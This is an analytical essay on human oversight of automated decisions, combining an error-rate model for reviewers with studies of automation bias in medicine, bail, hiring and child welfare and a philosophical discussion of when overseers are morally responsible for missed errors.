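Software with an error rate of 4 percent makes 400 errors in 10,000 decisions. An officer who catches 75 percent of them misses 100. If she also overrides 2 percent of the 9,600 correct decisions, she adds 192 errors, about two thirds of the 292 that remain. If she catches only 40 percent and overrides correct decisions at the same rate, 432 errors remain, more than the software makes alone.

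Review reduces errors only if the officer corrects more decisions than she spoils, that is, if

ec > (1 − e)w

More than half of an officer's overrides have to be right for her review to reduce the total number of errors. The officer who catches 75 percent of the machine's errors makes 492 overrides, of which 300 are right. The one who catches 40 percent makes 352, of which 160 are right. If the machine is wrong in 4 percent of cases and the officer wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct decisions, she has to catch 48 percent of its errors to break even.

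Better software makes the condition harder to meet. If the error rate falls to 1 percent and the officer works as well as before, her review turns 100 errors into 223. Even if she caught all 100, she would add 198 of her own. With c at 75 percent and w at 2 percent, review stops helping once e drops below about 2.6 percent. For review to help at an error rate of 1 percent, she would have to cut w below about 0.76 percent. She may well do so, because people interfere less with a system they have come to trust, but the same trust is likely to lower c.

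She can't easily fix this by being more suspicious either. A more suspicious officer overrides more decisions, correct and incorrect alike, so c and w rise together. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's readiness to raise an alarm and her ability to tell signals from noise. Only improving that ability raises c without also raising w.

The formula treats all errors alike, but claimants would not. Suppose all the software's errors are refusals of people entitled to money, and all the officer's wrong overrides pay people who are not entitled to it. An officer who catches 40 percent of the software's errors then spares 160 people a wrongful refusal but causes 192 overpayments. Many people would accept that trade, even though the total number of errors rises. If the software overpays and the officer wrongly refuses, the officer prevents 160 overpayments but wrongly refuses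 192 people, which looks much worse.

An office can also choose which decisions to review. Suppose the software can pick out the 1,000 claims it is least sure of, and these contain 300 of its 400 errors. The error rate e among these claims is 30 percent, so even the officer who catches 40 percent of errors is useful. She corrects 120 wrong decisions and makes 14 correct ones wrong, leaving 294 errors in total. That is almost as good as the better officer's result, and she reads only a tenth of the claims. However, no overseer sees the 100 errors in the other 9,000 claims.

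### Why overseers miss errors

Automation bias affects even people trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

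Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger than the effect measured across all of them. But every doctor in the trial was offered AI advice, so the trial can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without it.

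An overseer may follow a machine's recommendation for reasons other than poor judgment. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. A judge may be reluctant to overrule a high-risk score, and a doctor may fear the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure. If the judge releases the defendant and he reoffends, there will be a record that she was warned. An overseer in this position may see an error and still not correct it, so teaching her to spot errors would not raise c.

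Attention also fades when errors are rare. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in 1948 by having people watch a pointer move around a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. Vasquez's job in Tempe had much the same structure. Unlike automation bias, in which an overseer looks at the evidence and sides with the machine, faded attention keeps the overseer from looking at the evidence.

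Because rare errors are harder to catch, c may fall as e falls. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the most from a person and an AI together may require a worse AI, but this does not follow for joint errors alone. If the welfare office's software improved from 4 percent errors to 1 percent and the officer's catch rate dropped from 75 to 40 percent, joint errors would still fall from 100 to 60, though each remaining error would be much more likely to get past her.

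False alarms also make people less attentive. If software flags doubtful claims for review and nineteen flags in twenty are needless, the officer learns to click through them and misses the valid one. When the alarm is itself the machine's decision, such as an instruction to search someone, ignoring a true alarm is a wrong override, so false alarms raise w.

Time is a more basic limit. An officer who spends five minutes on each of 10,000 claims needs 833 hours, or about five months of work. At 30 seconds each, she needs about two weeks, but she will catch only what is visible at a glance. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrowing the options helps people in a hurry. They had 274 people, recruited online, oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. In each, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For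 some participants, software greyed out the least suitable actions, leaving four, two or one.

Participants chose better only when a single action was left, which gave them little to decide. They rejected every action in only a few dozen of 2,800 decisions, perhaps because doing nothing could not save the drone. The participants were not trained operators. None had more than seven seconds to decide, so the study can't show how much of the difficulty came from time pressure.

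Even a skilled overseer with plenty of time may miss many of the software's errors if she relies on the same evidence. Suppose an officer working alone decides 90 percent of claims correctly. If her mistakes were unrelated to the software's, she would be right about 90 percent of the claims it gets wrong. But a forged payslip that causes an error in the software will probably mislead her too. Her catch rate depends on her accuracy on the claims the software gets wrong, many of which are hard for anyone to judge.

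Sometimes the shared evidence comes from the overseer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a model can repeat a clinician's suggested diagnosis as though the model had reached it independently. The clinician may then mistake her own guess, now better worded, for a second opinion.

### Arrangements and the ways they fail

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human oversight into five categories, ordered from the least to the most human.

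| Where the failure lies | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI components | Unexpected inputs or outputs; a system that adapts itself in harmful ways |
| Process and workflow | Too little power, time or support for the overseer; late notification; unrealistic expectations |
| Human-machine interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible output; a confusing display; too little training |
| The human | Automation bias; fatigue; stress; intentions at odds with the task; lack of courage |
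| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or public expectations |

Only one of the five categories covers the overseer's own shortcomings, so an inquiry that stops at "human error" may have missed most of the causes. But the categories overlap, since a guard is often tired because of how somebody planned the shifts.

They also argue that their three grades of human involvement tend to fail in different ways. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. This role is passive, so the main dangers are fatigue, automation bias and a lack of nerve. They put the Tempe car in this grade, even though Vasquez could steer. In endpoint action, the person gives one final answer. A poor display, a late notice or a momentary bias can ruin that decision, and no later step can catch the mistake.

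The repeated exchanges in involved interaction offer the most chances to notice a problem, but they also bring more fatigue and confusion about roles, and the machine may adapt to its user in unintended ways. Many small exchanges can look like close supervision while changing very little. Chiodo and colleagues still think this arrangement has the greatest potential to be reliable. They are cautious about purely formal comparisons, partly because answering 20 yes-or-no questions in turn is computationally equivalent to picking one item from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million), even though a person can do only the first.

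The error formula fits endpoint action best, because there the machine makes one decision and the person keeps or replaces it. In trivial monitoring, halting a wrong decision doesn't produce a right one, so a claimant still has no money after an officer blocks a wrongful refusal. In involved interaction, there may be no separate machine decision to score, because the person's input has shaped the output from the start. Chiodo and colleagues support their account with case studies but do not measure how often each arrangement fails.

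One of their cases, the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, involved no AI. When fire broke out in the cathedral's attic, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that did not give the fire's exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone. French fire alarms do not alert the fire brigade automatically, so he had to send a guard up to look, a climb of about six minutes. The guard went to the attic of the building next door instead. The employee then phoned his manager, who didn't answer at first. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alarm. The system had correctly detected a fire, but the human check meant to prevent false callouts delayed the response.

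Something similar seems to have happened at the Melbourne Cricket Ground on 3 April 2025, when two men allegedly carried guns into a football match attended by 82,058 people (Reuters, *MCG to beef up security after lapse*, 2025). Spectators walked without stopping through scanners made by the American company Evolv. The scanners flag people who may be carrying weapons, and guards then search them, so Chiodo and colleagues class the arrangement as endpoint action. Police found the guns only after the men misbehaved and refused to leave.

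The stadium's chief executive, Stuart Fox, said that the scanners had identified "items of concern" and that the manual screening had broken down, as ACS's *AI scanners not to blame for guns incident says MCG* reports. The head of the Australian Football League gave a similar account. If they are right, this was closer to a wrong override than to a joint error, because the scanners correctly flagged the men and the guards in effect cleared them, though nobody was hurt.

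Why the guards failed is less clear. Conor Healy of IPVM, a firm that investigates security technology, told Robertson and Chwasta (2025), in *Security Breach at MCG Raises Questions About AI Screening Technology*, that the scanners' false-positive rate could range from 5 to 60 percent depending on the sensitivity setting, and that what people call human error may be "operator fatigue". The setting used that night is not public. A crowd of that size would set off about 4,100 false alarms at 5 percent and about 49,000 at 60 percent. Evolv says a two-lane scanner can handle 4,000 people an hour. At that flow, guards would face a false alarm every 18 seconds at the lower rate and every 1.5 seconds at the higher one, and a guard could work for years without an alarm ever leading to a gun.

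Under the five categories, the false alarms are a fault in the AI component, the guards' fatigue is a human fault, and the workflow links the two. Evolv had advertised in 2020 that its clients could cut screening costs by as much as 70 percent, and the stadium declined to say whether it now employed fewer guards. Neil Fergus, a security consultant who supports the technology, told Robertson and Chwasta that a properly calibrated system would produce very few false positives. But lowering the scanner's sensitivity to reduce false alarms would also make it miss more weapons. Guards search only the people it flags, so they would rarely catch a gun it missed (c is close to zero).

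### Measured catch rates and overrides

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments with enough data to fill in the whole formula. In it, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

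That is a clear success if the aim is to help physicians, but it looks worse as oversight of CORA. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (e = 12.5 percent), and that the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those (c = about 34 percent). CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of them (w = about 10 percent), mostly because they stuck to their own first answer. CORA alone would have made 92 errors, while the physicians using it made 128. At that rate of wrong overrides, they would have had to catch about 73 percent of CORA's errors to improve on it. These were written questions, however, and a physician with a patient in the room can often get information the software doesn't have by looking or asking.

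Physicians who started with the right answer were much less likely to keep it when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA, though these numbers are small. Trusting the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right 93 percent of the time when physicians judged that a citation supported it and 66 percent when they judged that none did. But this trust can let through errors that come with plausible evidence, and citations are a weak check on a machine when the machine selects them.

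Other medical trials also suggest that a doctor and an AI together can more easily outperform the doctor alone than the AI alone. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining a clinician's diagnosis with an AI's in a trial with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but working together was not clearly better than the AI alone. The same review describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

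Overseers correct only what they regard as an error. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

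The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. They somewhat favoured women when deciding without AI. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But they departed from the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so their independence did little to make decisions fairer. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

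The payments in the experiment may explain part of this. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employer that wants its overseers to catch discrimination probably has to reward them for it.

American bail decisions provide some of the best evidence on wrong overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. If judges override at random, they override right and wrong decisions at the same rate, so c equals w, and under the formula review helps only if the machine is wrong more than half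 the time. Overrides are not always rare. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations about 70 percent of the time.

Most of these judges would have made worse decisions if they had overruled the algorithm more often, so excessive deference was not their problem. But the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A court that could identify those judges might reasonably give them more discretion than their colleagues, though it would have to explain to defendants why the algorithm's influence depended on the judge's track record.

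### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most research on generative AI had appeared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from fixed options, as most overseers do. There was a possible gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

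The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One experiment in the collection shows this contrast with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone, barely better than guessing, and 69 percent with the AI.

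The machine was wrong 27 percent of the time in both tasks. For every hundred bird pictures, people corrected 17 more errors than they introduced, but for every hundred hotel reviews, they introduced 4 more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

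The averages in both analyses undermine the assumption that a decision must be safer because a person has checked it, but they don't prove that oversight is useless. Results vary widely between experiments, and an average score gives no extra weight to the rare disaster that an overseer may be there to prevent. Most of the experiments also gave people an AI adviser for a short task, while a real overseer may have years of experience with one system.

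### Oversight that helped

Child protection has produced some of the strongest evidence for human review. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some of the 4,681 children in the trial, the teams could consult an algorithm that gave a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of later entering foster care, but they were free to ignore it. When teams had the tool, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

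The workers achieved this by choosing better among the high-scoring children. They investigated no more of these children than before, so the improvement did not come from following the scores. Unlike the welfare officer with the forged payslip, the workers had evidence that the machine lacked, because the algorithm used only the family's past records and they also had the new allegation. The agency had deliberately limited the algorithm's information, partly to make clear to workers that their own diligence still mattered. The workers' notes suggest that the tool saved them some searching through old files and turned their attention to what had recently changed in the child's life. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases.

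The trial compared workers with and without the tool, so it directly shows only that the algorithm helped the workers. The law did not allow a test group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have fared, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Children did slightly better under workers with the tool than they would have under the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The evidence on equity was stronger. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm any further.

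A software glitch in a similar system gave researchers a more direct test of whether people catch errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where the glitch sometimes made the tool show call workers the wrong risk score. The workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's recommendations after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong. They could have discounted a wrong score without knowing about the glitch, because it clashed with the rest of the file.

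Another machine may be able to supply evidence when an overseer has none of her own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light. The light is useful only to the extent that the models fail on different cases, because it would be green for a mistake they had all learned.

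## Whether the overseer is morally responsible

There are strong reasons to blame an overseer who lets a machine's error through. She was the last person who could have prevented the harm. The programmers may have finished their work months earlier, knowing nothing about the particular pedestrian or patient, but she had the case in front of her. She had also accepted the job, and other people relied on her to do it. Employers usually tell overseers to use their own judgment, so a doctor who fails to overrule the software usually has to explain why, and can't say that her hospital ordered her to follow it.

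The overseer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, so the fact that the machine erred first does not excuse an overseer who misses one. Similarly, a lifeguard who fails to help a swimmer is not excused because the swimmer went too far out.

These facts show that the overseer had a duty to catch the error, but she may have had almost no chance of doing so. If the car's last-moment alert had been Vasquez's only clue to the danger, the control condition would have excused her, but she could have been watching the road. Accepting the job is also weaker grounds for blame if the employer misdescribed it. Someone who agrees to "monitor" a system, and then finds that this means deciding a case every 30 seconds, did not agree to answer for everything she misses.

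Many overseers have control in the narrow sense that they can press a button, so their better excuse is often that they could not have known the machine was wrong.

### Knowing what one is approving

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that overseers will often have this excuse unless they can see the reasons behind a machine's recommendation. They start by claiming that when a decision made with a machine's help seriously wrongs someone, some person should be responsible for it, partly because people who expect blame for a bad decision take more care over it, and partly as a matter of justice. To illustrate the point about justice, they compare April, a Black woman who loses a job opportunity because a hiring system discriminated against her, with Berta, who suffers harm in a natural disaster. Nobody caused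 Berta's harm, but many people set up and used the system that harmed April, and it seems that she should be able to demand an apology from one of them.

The developers, or the managers who bought the system, may not be the right people to hold responsible. They are at most indirectly responsible, through earlier choices, and there may be so many of them that nobody can single one out. They may have tested the system carefully and still failed to foresee a bias that affects only an unusual combination of characteristics. The system may even be the fairest anyone could have built, in which case they did nothing wrong by using it. Baum and colleagues conclude that closing the responsibility gap often requires a human in the loop who is directly responsible for the particular decision.

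In their example this person is Herbert, a personnel manager. Because the system is biased against Black women, it recommends rejecting April, and Herbert follows the recommendation. The system is accredited, which gives him good grounds for thinking it unbiased, so he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues compare him to someone who switches on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. Switching on the light and electrocuting the neighbour are one act under two descriptions, and the person is directly responsible for it only under a description she was in a position to know. Herbert is therefore responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

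An explanation would change this. If it showed Herbert that April's race and sex had counted against her, he would know that following the recommendation meant holding them against her. If it showed that the system had relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and begin to doubt the ranking.

Now suppose the person and the machine disagree. Herbert has gone through the ten best applications himself and put April in the top three because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a spell of work abroad. The system leaves her off its shortlist of three and gives no reasons. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he has to consider that the system may be biased or have a bug, or that it may have found a pattern he missed. For example, people with April's combination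 of strengths may tend to leave quickly for better jobs, in which case his reasons for hiring her would be reasons against it.

Herbert cannot tell which of these is true, so Baum and colleagues consider either choice arbitrary. He can't steer his decision towards any goal. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether to choose April. If he learned that the system had predicted that she would leave early, he could weigh that against her strengths, and might decide it hardly mattered for a two-year project.

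Oversight without explanations therefore faces a dilemma. When the system's recommendation matches Herbert's judgment, it adds nothing. When it conflicts with his judgment and his own reasons are inconclusive, he loses the knowledge he needs to be responsible for the decision, and taking that responsibility was the point of having him there.

One objection is that Herbert could follow whichever of the two has been right more often. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the two records may be equally good, or that nobody may know them, since a company rarely finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. That is plausible for hiring but less so for medicine. CORA, the system that the dermatology physicians consulted, was right far more often than they were. A physician who deferred to it because of its record would not have been deciding arbitrarily, and would have had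 a good excuse when it was wrong. A track record can therefore make a decision reasonable without making anyone blameworthy for the harm, so April would still have nobody to blame.

Another objection is that Herbert is uncertain rather than ignorant. He knows that such systems can have hidden biases, and that this one has just dropped a candidate he rated highly. Someone who sees a serious risk of wronging another person, and could easily reduce it, can be blameworthy for going ahead anyway. If Herbert could interview four people instead of three and doesn't, he seems responsible for risking wronging April, even if he is not responsible for discriminating against her.

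Explanations can also mislead, as CORA's citations did when they seemed to support a wrong answer. Baum and colleagues require an explanation to give the information that actually produced the output, not a story made up to fit it, but an overseer usually cannot check which she has received. A false explanation would give her a further excuse, but a true one that she has no time to read might count against her, because her employer could claim that she had been in a position to know.

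Baum and colleagues accept that keeping a human in the loop is not always worthwhile. If self-driving cars proved clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time to explain anything to a person, it might be better to let the cars drive alone and accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. They do not extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons, where they think too much is at stake.

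### Taking the machine's word for it

People often rely on what others tell them without hearing the reasons. A surgeon may reasonably rely on a radiologist's report that a scan is clear when deciding to operate, and if the radiologist was careless, the radiologist bears much of the blame. An overseer might hope to rely on a machine in the same way.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that she can't, because machines cannot give testimony. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it and to accept what follows from it. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, has not really grasped the claim. On this view, if machines cannot be responsible for anything, they cannot make assertions.

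Brandom's example is a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not told her so. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks and can justify a belief only if a person vouches for them. Usually someone already has, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, so people who think they are trusting a machine are in fact trusting other people.

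Sparrow and Flenady ask less of the overseer than Baum and colleagues do. They allow that a person can vouch for a machine without understanding how it works, if she has watched it perform reliably and her peers respect her judgment. But vouching for a system in general is different from vouching for a single output. If a regulator certifies that a system is right in 95 percent of cases, that can still be true when the system misreads a particular scan. The overseer is usually the one who has to decide whether to accept that reading.

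Sparrow and Flenady add that if someone disputes her decision, "the machine said so" may excuse her but does not justify the claim. However, she needs only an excuse to avoid blame. The excuse is fairly good if a competent regulator had vouched for the system and nothing in the case suggested an error. It is much worse if she had contrary evidence in front of her and ignored it because of automation bias.

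One could object that a reliable signal is a reason for belief whether or not anyone stands behind it, since people read thermometers without asking who vouches for them. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that somebody made and tested the thermometer, and they already accept that one can learn something from the parrot. The disagreement may therefore matter little for what an overseer should believe. It matters more for who has to answer when the belief is false, because a machine can't take any of the radiologist's blame the way she can take some of the surgeon's. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never made or could not have stood behind. A compulsory signature can have this effect, since it makes an overseer seem to vouch for an output she had no means of checking.

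### What a hurried reviewer lacks

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that must hold for an overseer to reduce a system's risks.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | An available action that would make a relevant difference | A stop button that doesn't work; an option that lasts only a split second |
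| Understanding ("epistemic access") | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Time pressure; exhaustion; automation bias |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through | Exhaustion; work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, with due regard for other interests | Low motivation; prejudice; a second role with conflicting goals |

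On their definition, an overseer who has the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Her oversight is effective if she also has fitting intentions, which they sum up as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what is at stake.

Bad overseers can therefore differ in moral responsibility even when the results look identical to the people affected. An admissions officer who deliberately lowers the rankings of applicants of colour has power, understanding and self-control, so he is fully responsible for the harm he does. An officer who means well but cannot understand the rankings is not responsible for the harm he fails to prevent.

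The welfare officer who has 30 seconds for each claim can reject the software's decision, is awake and in control of what she does, and may care a great deal about the claimants. She mainly lacks understanding. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she is not responsible for missing a forged payslip that takes five minutes to detect, though she may be responsible for missing a wrong date of birth that anyone could see at a glance. If the system gave her only an instant to object, she would also lack power. At the end of a ten-hour shift, she might lose some self-control as well.

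She could check any claim thoroughly, but not every claim. She could have caught the error in a particular file by spending five minutes on it, but she had no reason to pick that file over the hundreds of others. She would be blameworthy if she had ignored a sign that it was unusual, or had spent her spare minutes on something else. Otherwise, the fault lies in the number of files, which someone else decided.

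Some hurried reviewers have less of an excuse because they are aware of how little they know about the cases they decide. A doctor who signs denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, may not know that a particular patient needed the test. But she knows that she is denying claims without reading them and that some of the patients will probably need what she denies, and knowingly doing that is bad enough. The welfare officer is also aware of the risk, but she at least uses the time she has to examine the cases.

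An overseer can also see an error and let it pass. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable tends to make people more attentive, but that an overseer who has to file a report on every override may stop overriding. An overseer who lets an error pass for this reason has power, understanding and self-control, so she is responsible. Her employer's pressure may reduce the blame, and would reduce it more if she risked losing her job by overriding than if she only had to file a report.

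### Charging a lapse to an earlier choice

Vasquez's case is difficult for any test that considers only the moment of failure. She did not know then that Herzberg was in the road, but only because she had looked away.

Philosophers handle such cases by tracing, which means grounding responsibility for a later failure in an earlier choice. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He could not have avoided her at that moment, but he could have avoided getting drunk, and he knew, or should have known, what drinking might lead to. Tracing works only if the person met both the control condition and the epistemic condition when making the earlier choice.

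Ignorance can also be traced to an earlier fault. Holly Smith calls an act that leaves a person without knowledge she will later need a "benighting act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this with John, who presses a button in a gym, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John had thrown away the staff instructions unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance would be his own fault and would not excuse him. Vasquez's glances at the console were benighting acts in a fairly literal sense. Her ignorance traces back only seconds, to something her training and Uber's rules had warned her about.

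Her lawyers say she was reading staff messages on a work phone. If Uber expected operators to keep up with messages while the car was moving, her earlier choice was partly what her employer wanted, though she could still have waited until the car stopped.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have defended a very demanding view of what a person must have known at the earlier moment to be blamed. They argue that someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is her fault. It is her fault only if it came from an earlier act for which she is to blame, such as failing to read the instructions. If she did not realise that this act was wrong either, she is to blame for it only if that ignorance was also her fault, and so on backwards. Blame must therefore trace back to an act that she did while consciously believing that, all things considered, she should not do it. As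 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people seldom do wrong this knowingly, so the argument casts doubt on most ordinary blame. On this view, Vasquez would escape blame if she had thought, through no fault of her own, that a quick look down was harmless.

Some critics of this argument hold that a belief need not be at the front of one's mind, so an operator who knows the phone rule can be culpable for breaking it even if she is not thinking about it at the time. Others think it is enough to be aware of a risk. William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given her abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so because of a vice such as laziness or overconfidence. Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect people to correct a fault that they do not recognise as one. His objection has little force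 when an overseer's employer has told her about the fault, but it is much stronger if she has never been trained on how machines fail.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, raises a different problem, which is that people sometimes seem responsible for actions they could not have foreseen at any suitable earlier time. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 decides to become a jerk because jerks seem to do better with girls. Rudeness becomes second nature to him, and decades later, as a manager, he lays off a group of employees cruelly without giving it any thought. Jeff seems responsible for this, but no 15-year-old could foresee how he would one day dismiss his staff. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, refine the epistemic condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

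Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee the layoffs, only that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk, and he could have foreseen that. Ruben, another of Vargas's characters, comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his small niece in the air as he always does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini argue that he likewise could have known he might drop her, even though he could not have known he would that day. But they think that if Paulina was really paralysed by fear while an alligator attacked her son, she was not responsible for failing to save him, so there is no responsibility to trace to an earlier choice. By the same reasoning, an operator paralysed by fear at the wheel would not be responsible for failing to act.

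This reply is convincing for Vasquez, who only had to foresee that someone might be in the road while she was looking down, not that it would be a woman with a bicycle. But almost anything is foreseeable if described broadly enough. Everyone who becomes an overseer can foresee that she will someday miss an error and that someone may suffer for it. If that were enough, responsibility for every missed error would trace back to accepting the job, and no overseer would ever have an excuse. The earlier choice must also have been a bad one, given what the person knew and what else she could have done. Getting drunk before driving meets this condition, but taking a job as a safety driver usually doesn't.

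This means that some overseers could be at fault for taking the job. A doctor who claims experience with a system she has never used has made a bad choice, and she is responsible for the errors she later misses through inexperience. But when people start work without enough training, their employer has usually assured them that it was sufficient. The new employee at Notre-Dame had no reason to think that accepting the shift was reckless, even though one could trace his mistakes to that decision.

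Other choices are too constrained for the overseer to deserve much blame. When Uber removed the second operator, Vasquez could have resigned, but someone else would have sat alone in the car. A welfare officer who refuses to work at 30 seconds a claim may lose her job without helping any claimant. She might still be at fault for never reporting that the pace was unsafe, if reporting it was easy and had some chance of success.

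The hardest cases involve complacency that grows slowly. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which an overseer of a reliable system turns her attention to other tasks, suffers no bad consequences, and checks less and less. Like Jeff, she becomes careless without ever deciding to. If she noticed that she had stopped opening the files, she can be responsible from that point on. But if her attention simply faded, as it did for Mackworth's subjects, she may have made no earlier choice to which we could trace her responsibility. Whoever set the length of her shift did make a choice, and could have foreseen that her attention would decline.

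*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies the idea of culpable ignorance too broadly in the case of a radiologist who defers to an opaque system. It argues that using the system leaves clinicians with less insight into their diagnoses, and doing without it leaves them with ordinary human bias and fallibility, so "No matter what you choose, you will be culpably ignorant of *something*." But if both choices lead to ignorance, ignorance alone cannot make the radiologist culpable. She would be culpable for choosing the option that was clearly worse for her patients, or for not learning what she could about the system's known errors.

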